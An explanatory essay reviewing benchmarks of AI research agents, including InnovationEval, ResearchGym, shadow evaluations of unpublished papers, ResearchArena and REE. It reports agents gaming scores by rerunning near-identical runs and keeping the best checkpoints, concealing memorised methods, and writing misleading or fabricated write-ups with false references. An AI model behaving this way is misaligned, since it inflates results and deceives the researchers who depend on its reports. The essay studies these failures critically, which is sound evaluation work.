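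GRPO, a common post-training method, has the model attempt the same question several times and scores each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) explains that GRPO spreads this adjustment evenly over the tokens in an attempt. Suppose a model writes a program to add up a list of numbers, and the program's only mistake is starting from the second number. GRPO makes the whole program less likely, including the parts that were right. If every attempt in the group fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that group.

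SDPO uses the error message. Suppose a test reports that the first number is missing from the total. A second copy of the model receives the question and this message, then calculates how likely it would be to choose each possible token at every point in the original program, without writing a new one. The two copies' probabilities are similar almost everywhere, but they differ where the program sets its starting point. There, the original model gave the second number a probability of 70 percent and the first 30 percent, while the second copy gives them 10 percent and 90 percent. Training moves the original model's probabilities toward the second copy's, so most of the change happens at the mistake. With enough training, the model should get the starting point right without a message.

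*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) writes the quantity that SDPO minimizes as a sum over the tokens *t* of an attempt:

Σ KL( π(· | *x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>) ‖ π(· | *x*, *f*, *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>) )

π stands for the model's probabilities for the next token, *x* for the question, *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> for the attempt so far and *f* for the feedback. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the example, the faulty starting point contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9), or about 1.03. A token contributes nothing when the copies assign the same probabilities.

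SDPO is a small change from on-policy distillation, a 2024 method in which a separate teacher model corrects a student model's attempts token by token. In SDPO, the student itself, given feedback, acts as the teacher. The training data of the models in InnovationEval probably covered most of the method's components.

SDPO is harder to implement than to describe. The quality of the corrections depends on how well the model uses feedback, and the original paper has separate sections on keeping training stable, time and memory, and approximating the comparison between the two copies. An agent could understand the idea and still get one of these details wrong.

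### Five attempts at the same problem

Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for more than two weeks, and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, interpret the results and decide when to give up.

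InnovationEval is a fixed-goal task, which sets the problem and the score to improve but leaves the method open. An agent could match SDPO's score with a completely different technique, so Wang and colleagues' objection to rewarding rediscovery does not apply.

Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. If the existing technique scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would score 53.5. But it made training much slower, and a technique can look better simply because it has had longer to run. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time, and counted only the improvements that the task's rules allowed, the figure dropped to 15 percent, or 51.5 in the example. Even this small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to, while Fable 5 gained nothing.

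GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was still working on the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorized its details. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | Access to the answer | What the agent did | Gain compared with SDPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Drew on earlier methods | 35%, or 15% after adjustment |
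| Fable 5 | None | Found no useful technique | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorized | Rebuilt part of SDPO without naming it | The highest score, but short of SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorized | Tried SDPO, then abandoned it | Short of SDPO |
| Fable 5 | Full text of the paper | Attempted the task with the paper to hand | Short of SDPO |

Astra's description of its method never mentioned SDPO, but Astra had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye believe that memorization explains most of its score. A reader who saw only the score and Astra's description could easily have mistaken the method for Astra's own discovery. To test whether a model can discover something, an evaluator therefore has to know what was in its training data or check the record of its work for signs of recall.

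### How reruns inflated the results

Sol and Fable 5 both reported better results than they had achieved. When they could not find an improvement, they repeated almost identical training runs. Scores on such runs vary by chance, so an agent that keeps the best of many can make a useless technique look good.

Reporting only the best of several runs can inflate a score substantially. Suppose a technique does nothing, so its true score is 50, and scores vary between runs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of five runs will score about 52.3, the best of ten about 53.1 and the best of 20 about 53.7. With SDPO at 60, an agent that reported the best of ten would appear to have achieved about 31 percent of SDPO's gain. Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a run, can inflate the score further.

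Repeating a run is good practice if the researcher reports the average. Ten runs with a standard deviation of 2 points give an average with a typical error of about 0.6 points (2/√10), which makes it easier to tell a real gain from luck. The best human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal repeated runs for this reason. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns at all.

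In the transcripts, both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what it is supposed to measure. They leave open whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently. The write-ups were also misleading about novelty. They described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the models had drawn on in their reasoning.

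Agents can do the same in replication, as Codex did on one of the Replica tasks, but it usually does less damage there because the original paper is separate evidence for the finding. When an agent reports a technique that nobody has tried, its own experiments may be the only evidence that it works. Both agents therefore failed to show that their answers were correct, whether or not their ideas were good, and people had to check all their results.

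### What the idea was worth

Even the agents that had the idea did not match SDPO, so Owen and Bye conclude that execution is still a bottleneck. This is evidence against the view that replication is the easy part of research, at least for a method like SDPO.

It is harder to say how much the idea helped. Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain without the paper. The remaining 85 percent is the gap between Sol and Astra plus the gap between Astra and SDPO. The gap between Sol and Astra may reflect the value of knowing the idea, but Astra is also a newer and more capable model, so it might have beaten Sol without seeing the paper. Sol and Fable 5 got different results under the same conditions, which shows how much the outcome can depend on the model or on luck.

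Fable 5 is the only model that attempted the problem both with and without the paper, so its two results make the cleanest comparison. It gained nothing without the paper and still fell short when given it, even though it then had the complete idea.

The comparison would say more about ideation if agents could reliably reproduce SDPO. To discover a method, an agent has to think of it and then get it to work:

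P(discovery) = P(thinking of a good method) × P(getting it to work)

Suppose an agent matches a paper's gain in 40 percent of attempts when it has the paper and in 4 percent when it does not. If it executes its own ideas as well as published ones, it must think of a good enough method about 10 percent of the time (0.04/0.4). In InnovationEval, no agent matched SDPO under any condition, so the same calculation would divide zero by zero and give no estimate. The agents may have had poor ideas, or they may have had a good one and failed to get it to work.

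Fable 5.1's attempt makes the second possibility more plausible. It tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments, even though it had probably read that SDPO worked. An agent that thought of SDPO itself, with no published result to encourage it, might have given up sooner. Anyone who saw only the final submission would then have concluded that the agent never had the idea.

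This also means that the 10 percent in the example probably underestimates how often the agent thinks of a good idea. If the agent gave up sooner on its own good ideas and got only 20 percent of them to work, it would have to think of one in 20 percent of attempts to succeed in 4 percent of attempts (0.04/0.2).

Astra's and Fable 5.1's results are weaker evidence about replication than Fable 5's results when it was given the paper. The task required a new technique, so a faithful copy of SDPO would not really have answered it. Fable 5.1 presented one change of its own as its main novelty, though this contributed little to its score. The two models might have come closer to SDPO if Epoch AI had asked them to reproduce it.

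InnovationEval also measures replication more strictly than PaperBench, because it counts only the improvement in the trained model. One mistake can make training unstable, so an agent could implement nine-tenths of SDPO correctly and gain nothing. On PaperBench, the correct parts of Astra's partial version of SDPO might have earned a respectable score. This difference in scoring may explain some of the gap between high replication scores and poor results on a task like this.

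The study covers one paper and a few attempts, so it is weak evidence about how agents would do on other problems. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because Epoch AI chose it after it had succeeded, and most research teams that set out to improve post-training will not produce anything as good. Agents that fell short of SDPO may still have done as well as a typical team would have with the same goal and the same 3,000 hours. The results do support the narrower conclusion that these agents could not be relied on to carry out such a project alone.

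The results may also go out of date quickly as models improve. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. On TasteVal, the best model did not have to write the code, and it outperformed human experts. This is consistent with the idea that implementation held back the agents in InnovationEval, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

### Hints about known improvements

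An older benchmark avoids one of InnovationEval's main problems by giving the same agents different amounts of information. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) uses the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model, a version of GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three over 21 successive records.

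For each of 19 improvements, the agent starts with the code for the previous record and tries to match the next one. It may get no hint, or it may get pseudocode for the change, a description in ordinary language, a short imitation of a research paper, or some combination of the three. With a hint, the agent has to implement an improvement that somebody else found instead of finding one itself. The starting code, hardware and measure of success are the same with or without a hint.

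The score is the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovers:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes and the new one 8, an agent that takes 9.5 minutes has recovered a quarter of the speedup (0.5/2). If the same agent recovers half when it has a description of the change, the extra quarter measures how much the description helped. InnovationEval doesn't allow this calculation for Sol or Astra, because each attempted the task under only one condition.

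The agents ran on models from early 2025 or before, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they struggled to match the records even with detailed hints. Zhao and colleagues also gave them considerable help with the search, through a system around each model that generated several versions of the code, ran them, and then tried to fix a broken version or improve the fastest one. These results provide little evidence about current models, but they are consistent with InnovationEval, where agents that had the idea still could not fully carry it out.

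The value of a hint should also depend on what it describes. One record came from Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network during training, which researchers later found useful for much larger models. Other records came from well-known techniques, such as doing some arithmetic at lower precision to save time. An agent given a description of Muon doesn't have to invent it, whereas an agent told to use lower precision may learn nothing it would not have tried anyway. An average over all 19 tasks mixes the two kinds of hint, so it would be more useful to compare hints separately for inventions and for routine engineering.

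Zhao and colleagues call reproduction "a necessary (but not sufficient) skill" for an agent that does research on its own. This is true in the sense that a researcher has to be able to carry out experiments, but an agent doesn't necessarily have to be able to reproduce a particular record before it can beat the previous one. An agent without a hint can choose an improvement that it knows how to implement, which may be easier than having to implement somebody else's from a hint.

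Later speedruns show that an agent can make progress without a new idea. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar competition to train an image classifier, in which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved on an existing record mainly by shortening the training. The starting code used 10.5 epochs, and every run of both models settled on between 9.0 and 9.75. Fable introduced new changes. All three models got faster results, so a reader could not tell from the times alone which of them had contributed an idea. Each solution's score came from 200 runs, which guarded against lucky results.

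Researchers have since tested more models for longer. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 leading models at a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that focuses on the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the network. Some attempts lasted eight days. With several attempts per model, an evaluator can see how much of the difference between models is due to luck, which is difficult with InnovationEval's few attempts. But no agent in this test receives the answer, so the test cannot show how much the answer would have helped.

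### Five papers with the method removed

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) withheld the methods of five papers rather than one. The five, chosen from 1,387 conference papers from 2025, cover subjects including reinforcement learning and explaining predictions about data that change over time. The researchers removed the original method from each paper's code but kept the data, the older methods used for comparison and the scoring program. The agent had up to 24 hours on a single graphics processor to propose a new method and beat the older ones.

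The team then put each withheld method back and confirmed that it produced roughly the scores in the paper. This showed that the published gain was achievable with the code and data the agents received. The agents also started with working software, so they could not fail simply by installing the wrong version of something.

An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts at each of the five problems. It beat the older methods in one of the 15 attempts, by 11.5 percent. That attempt also beat the human authors' solution to the problem, which came from a paper that a leading conference had selected for distinction. One success in 15 is compatible with a true success rate from less than 1 percent to about 32 percent, even if the attempts were independent. Agents running on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also succeeded occasionally and failed often, and all three models are now old.

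The 14 failures could reflect poor execution as well as a lack of good ideas. Each problem consists of several sub-tasks, such as testing the method on different datasets, and on average the agent produced valid results for only 26.5 percent of them. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that it was impatient, managed its time badly, placed too much confidence in weak hypotheses and had trouble running experiments in parallel. Its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. These problems include failures of research taste, such as overconfidence in a weak hypothesis, and failures of execution, such as losing track of parallel experiments. ResearchGym did not test agents that were given the missing method, so the success rate alone cannot show which kind of failure mattered more.

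*InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 tasks in language-model research, gives some reason to think that the kind of problem matters too. Models showed promise on tasks that mainly required code but struggled on algorithmic ones. SDPO would be among the harder tasks, since it changes the rule by which a model learns.

A high score on ResearchGym can also be weak evidence of discovery. To compare different problems, Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the human authors' score. If an older method scores 80 and the human authors' method scores 84, an agent that simply runs the older method gets 80/84, or 95 percent. The same agent would get zero on InnovationEval's scale, which counts only the improvement over the older method.

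One success in 15 could be a good record for an agent looking for new methods, though it would be a poor one for an agent reproducing published work, because people who rely on a replication need it to be right nearly every time. If each attempt has a 1 in 15 chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have about an even chance of at least one success (1 − (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50). At the $10 to $20 that an attempt cost in ResearchGym, ten would cost only $100 to $200.

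The calculation works only if someone can recognize the success. ResearchGym's scoring program makes this fairly easy, and a second AI system checked the records for signs of cheating. In InnovationEval, the agents' own reports were misleading. An agent that makes many attempts and keeps the best can also mistake luck for discovery, so a research team that ran such an agent repeatedly would need to retest the best result in fresh runs before believing it.

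## Shadow evaluations on questions from unpublished papers

The agents in InnovationEval and ResearchGym had a score to raise, so they could tell whether a change had helped. Many research questions have no such score. The researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question, and may discover halfway through that the plan was bad.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked each paper's authors to grade the results as they would conference submissions. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents cannot look up the findings or remember them from training, whereas some agents in InnovationEval probably did. The graders have also spent months on the same question, so a paper that only looks good should be unlikely to impress them.

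### The trouble with peer review

Some developers have tested their systems by submitting papers the systems wrote to conferences. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence of research ability because conference reviewing is unpredictable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance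 of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰).

AI reviewers are cheaper, but they seem to be even worse at telling good papers from bad. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a program that reads only the manuscript, on 200 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones on a ten-point scale, but the program's scores differed by only 0.25. The human gap is larger partly because those scores helped decide which papers were accepted. The program also gave papers by Anthropic's Claude Code a slightly higher average score than human submissions, although many of them had serious flaws that a reader could find only by checking the code and logs.

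This makes some recent claims hard to interpret. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) reports that an autonomous system's papers earned higher average ratings than human papers from leading conferences, but AI reviewers gave those ratings. The system's methods also outperformed the best human ones. This is better evidence, but only of success on problems that come with a score.

### Two questions and six days

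One of the questions in the shadow evaluations came from a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which Kirgis and colleagues call the Personas paper. Developers can make a language model more cheerful or more formal by training it further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The researchers wanted to know whether developers could treat these changes as positions on a map of personality traits, and use the map to measure, combine and control them.

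The other question came from a group that included Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto. It concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. If a hospital used one on patient records and new patients differed from earlier ones, the model might become less accurate without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped, but not when the data changed in harmless ways. It also had to explain why its approach suited this type of model in particular.

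Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working). For each question, it had $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, and internet access. It could delegate work to helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The team intervened to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

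The original authors gave the two papers these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found its experiments bizarre and hard to understand. Nguyen wrote that the alarm in the TabPFN paper was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another.

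The graders also praised the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Africa was interested in the Personas project's side result that training a model on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly more generally.

### Five ways the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues traced the poor results to five recurring failures in the agents' logs. The failures belong to different stages of research.

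The agents misjudged what would count as good evidence, which is a failure of planning and of research taste. In the Personas project, the agent picked five traits, including "cheerful" and "verbose", without a principled reason. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list. Training a model on cheerful text will make it use more cheerful words, so this measure was likely to show success even if the model's personality had not changed more deeply. When the agent tried ten traits, the results no longer held.

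The agents also started well but ran short of ideas mid-project, when they needed a stronger experiment or a new way to frame the question. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less. One AI reviewer complained that the final Personas draft contained "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". Africa noticed that each time the agent dropped a hypothesis, the next one was narrower and duller.

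The TabPFN agent abandoned individual approaches too quickly and took too long to reconsider the whole project. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it could have started again, but it wrote a paper arguing that alarms based on the model's inner workings offered no advantage. Nguyen called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had failed to interpret its results well and to decide well what to do next. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had not found an answer.

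Both agents planned poorly and used their resources badly. The Personas agent set aside 42 hours to explore different methods but settled on one after five. It spent just over a third of its model credits, and the TabPFN agent spent about 40 percent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the draft.

As the days passed, the agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, an execution failure at the writing stage for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

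### Engineering without an answer

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The bug in OpenClaw was the only technical obstacle that people had to remove. Before the experiments, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. That would have been reasonable to expect of the agents in the 2025 PaperBench results, which wrote a lot of code but rarely got it to produce anything.

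The agent could run hundreds of experiments in a week without help, but it did not show the sense of which ones were worth running that a person with that skill would normally have. Engineering skill alone can still accomplish a lot. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar, earlier agent that built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, making only two errors.

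Engineering and research are not completely separate, though. A replication test can also detect wasted time and forgotten instructions, as PaperBench did when most models stopped early. An agent can also finish the engineering without getting it right. The TabPFN agent wrote its own version of a rival method even though the original code was public, and Nguyen asked whether the two performed equally well. An agent replicating a paper could check its version against the published figures.

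A cleaner test is now possible because the original Personas paper has come out. Someone could give the paper to the same agent and ask it to replicate the work. Success would show that the agent could carry out the paper's experiments but could not come up with anything as good by itself.

Even without that test, the results are strong evidence against the claim that skill at execution is sufficient for original research. The graders objected mainly to the choice of data, the choice of experiments and the conclusions, and better code would have fixed none of these. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that execution is always sufficient, so the study's small sample of two papers matters less here. The study did not compare agents with different replication scores, so it does not rule out the weaker claim that agents with higher scores tend to do better research.

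These agents began with ideas that experts found reasonable, then tested them badly and drew the wrong conclusions. Critics of replication tests usually predict a different failure, that agents will struggle to come up with a good idea. A researcher who judged only the agents' opening proposals, as in the first Stanford study, would have missed most of what went wrong.

The original authors wrote the questions, so the evaluations did not test whether the agents could choose one. The questions did not hint at a solution, but they included a good deal of guidance. For example, the Personas agent was asked to find out whether traits could vary independently and to test their effect on at least one behavior it had not trained for. The agents failed even though people had already done part of the planning.

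### Objections and follow-up runs

Two papers cannot establish how often agents fail. An agent that succeeds half the time would fail on both a quarter of the time. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and present the study as early evidence. Grading each paper takes an expert days, so a large sample would require a lot of expert time.

The study also lacked a human comparison group. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and most people would struggle to write a publishable paper in six days. ICLR accepts only about 32 percent of submissions, so rejection alone does not show that someone cannot do research. The team replies that the agents left much of their budget unspent and that the graders complained about the quality of the experiments, not the number. That is a good answer to the objection that the agents had too little time, but a comparison with a competent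 graduate student given the same question and deadline would still be useful.

The graders had their own solutions and knew that an AI had written the papers, which probably influenced them somewhat. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which the agent had never seen. But his more serious criticisms, such as the circular measure and the arbitrary traits, do not depend on preferring his own approach. AI reviewers without access to the original papers also raised many of these criticisms, though their agreement is only modest support because they may reject nearly everything. Other experts can judge the Personas attempt, but in August the team was still withholding the TabPFN attempt because the original paper was not public.

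A better scaffold might have prevented some of the failures. A bug in OpenClaw reset the TabPFN session 14 times and the Personas session five times. Each reset erased some of the agent's context, which could help explain why it forgot instructions. But the team points out that the two projects failed in similar ways despite the different number of resets. The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after some trial runs, with little success. An outside expert cited in 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, thought a stricter scaffold would solve some of the problems.

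To test this objection, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a scaffold made by the model's developer. The new agent did better in one respect, finding a real dataset with shifted data, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before properly testing its best candidate, and left nearly 100 hours unused. It also made no new contribution. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw was the main cause, although the team spent less time refining the Codex setup and reports no scores from the original authors for this attempt.

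The team's views may also have affected the study. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They recruited collaborators with other views, who disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just got stuck with their first approach. For future studies, they hope to include opponents in the core team.

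The results may already be out of date, since newer models may well do better. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, although it had a score to guide it. Only a repeat of the shadow evaluations could show whether that ability carries over to questions without a score. The team planned further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

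### When agents choose the question

ResearchArena, the project in which Zhang and colleagues compared AI reviewers with human ones, gave agents more freedom. Each agent received only a field, such as computer vision or operating system design, and had to find its own question, run the experiments and write a paper. Three agents each made three attempts in all 13 fields, producing 117 papers.

Reviewers who could inspect the code and logs gave lower scores than the program that read only the manuscripts, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that no paper was good enough for a leading conference. This verdict relies partly on AI judgment, because the reviewers were the same three agents. The researchers checked all the papers themselves, but they concentrated on whether the results and references were genuine and left novelty to the AI reviewers. They found problems at very different rates:

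| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

A replication test could expose an agent that misreports its results or skips planned experiments. It would be much less likely to expose an agent that runs too few experiments, because the paper being replicated specifies which datasets and comparisons to use. Codex was the most honest of the three agents, yet two-fifths of its papers were based on too little evidence, often because it had called them pilot studies.

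Codex's average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when Zhang and colleagues replaced its single graphics processor with eight more powerful ones. But the attempts cost only about $9 per paper, and the models were older than those in the shadow evaluations. In the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 had far more time and money, and Kirgis and colleagues found no fabricated results in its final papers. Its helper agents had misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

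ResearchArena does not measure how original the agents' questions were. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) offers some evidence on this from ideas that agents developed from existing papers. Only 10.5 percent of the ideas contained a research question missing from those papers, while 90.4 percent contained a new method. Starting from existing papers may have encouraged the agents to keep the papers' questions.

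*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) reports the largest trial so far, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People provided the topics and computers, and the agents produced 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

The agents were good at checking results when they ran the code. In audits, they recalculated the main findings of other studies from the saved data and confirmed every claim they tested. An agent editing the journal read the code behind three submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. In one of them, a script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Agents that reviewed only the text did much worse, catching the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raising the same objection to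 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

The agents also interpreted results poorly. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent presented this as proof of no effect. The TabPFN agent made a similar mistake when it concluded from a few failures that a whole approach offered no advantage.

Few of the agents' studies contained new ideas. The researchers compared 125 of these studies on continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, with 166 human papers from leading conferences. According to Maier, 90 percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a measure or a phenomenon, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. The comparison favors the humans because conferences had already rejected weaker human papers, but that selection cannot explain the whole gap. Even if a conference had accepted only the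 best third of the agents' studies, including all 25 that introduced something new, those 25 would have made up about 60 percent of the accepted studies.

A broader comparison found a much smaller difference. Two AI judges rated 202 of the agents' studies against similar human preprints, which may not have passed any review. The agents scored 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale and about two points higher for rigor. These scores deserve little weight because the judges read only the text, and every text-only judge the researchers tested in the project failed a simple check involving scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured replication process. Studies from the other 34 laboratories scored about the same as the human preprints.

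## Agents that improve on expert solutions when the goal is fixed

The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they chose poorly. Agents do much better when someone has already defined success as a score that a program can calculate. InnovationEval set such a goal and no agent matched the human solution, but it covered only one problem. On a set of 100 problems released in November 2026, the best agents usually beat the experts.

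### The Research Entrance Exam

*REE* (Xuan, 2026), the Research Entrance Exam, takes its problems from active research in 23 scientific domains, and experts in each domain reviewed them. An agent starts with a working program and has up to 12 hours to improve it. It can edit or replace the program and test changes on development data. The final score is based on hidden test cases.

To turn the picture-dropping project into a problem of this kind, one might give the agent a program that trains an image classifier in the ordinary way, a collection of pictures and a limit on computation. The agent's score would be the classifier's accuracy on a separate set of pictures. The two researchers' rule would be the expert solution, and the agent could use any method to beat it, such as dropping pictures, shrinking them or changing how quickly the classifier learns.

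According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), an agent wins a problem only if its final program scores higher than the expert solution. Claude Opus 5.5 won 86 of the 100 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol won 81, GLM-5.3 won 67, and Grok 4.7 won 61. Opus won 72 problems by more than five points. Both leading agents passed the expert solutions within two hours on average.

Each agent attempted each problem only once. One attempt is weak evidence of how reliably an agent could solve a particular problem, but luck should mostly average out over 100 problems. The margin of error on a result of 86 is about seven points either way, so the agents are still well ahead of the expert solutions, though Opus's lead over Sol could be chance. The hidden tests also protect against what happened in InnovationEval, where agents repeated nearly identical runs and kept the best, because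 a lucky result on the development data does little to raise an agent's score on unseen cases.

Beating an established solution is easier than beating an expert who has 12 hours to improve on it. Researchers usually want a method that works on many problems, whereas an agent can tailor its program to a single one. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts on AI research tasks when time was short and lost to them when it was long. REE can't show whether this has changed, because it compares agents with finished solutions. TasteVal is better evidence because experts attempted the same tasks, and Opus 5.5 outperformed them.

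Averaging results over different problems requires a common scale, since one problem may measure accuracy and another speed. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a set of 29 machine-learning tasks published in September 2026, shows how such a scale can work. A trivial solution usually gets 0 and a strong reference solution 0.5. For measures with a known best value, such as accuracy, the basic formula is:

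reward = *u* / (1 + *u*), where *u* = log(*d*<sub>0</sub>/*d*) / log(*d*<sub>0</sub>/*d*<sub>ref</sub>)

Here *d* is the distance between the agent's result and a perfect one, and *d*<sub>0</sub> and *d*<sub>ref</sub> are the same distance for the trivial solution and the reference. Suppose the trivial classifier gets 40 percent of pictures wrong and the reference gets 20 percent wrong. An agent that gets 10 percent wrong has halved the errors twice, while the reference halved them once, so *u* = 2 and the reward is 2/3. A small gain in accuracy raises the reward more near the top of the scale than lower down, because progress near the top is usually harder.

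### A better student than its teacher

In machine learning, the most striking result on a fixed goal concerns the AI safety problem of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, which people may one day have to do. Researchers study this by having a weak language model teach a stronger one. The weak model makes mistakes, so they look for ways to train the stronger model that keep it from simply learning them.

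The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full potential − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80 with perfect teaching, a student that reaches 70 has recovered 0.5 of the gap between them. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap, equivalent to a score of 64.6 in this example.

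*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents' work on the same problem. The Decoder reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each received a deliberately vague starting direction, a workspace, a shared forum and access to a server that scored their attempts. They proposed ideas, tested them and decided what to try next. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 0.97 of the gap, or 79.4 in the example, at a cost of about $18,000.

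The agents had much more working time than two people, who would put in 112 hours if they worked eight hours a day for seven days. At $22 an hour, a company can easily afford the extra time, so the difference matters more for judging the agents' ability than for predicting their use. The results also vanished in production, according to The Decoder's headline, which is a greater weakness. The agents had improved a score on particular models and data, and a method can do that by exploiting features of the setup that do not exist elsewhere.

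A later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), compared agents' ideas with people's more directly. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train faults such as deception and flattery out of a model, one fault at a time. On average, they beat the best human ideas after six hours. Giving the agents human-written ideas to start from did not improve their results. These findings suggest that agents don't need people to supply the ideas, at least when they can use a benchmark to find out quickly which of their own are good.

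### A faster classifier, with shortcuts

It is easier to see what an agent contributed in the CIFAR-10 speed contest, which Fable 5 and two other models entered. The goal is to minimize the time one graphics processor takes to train a program that labels small pictures with 94 percent accuracy. Fable 5 started from a record of 1.98 seconds and cut it to 1.83, a 7.6 percent improvement.

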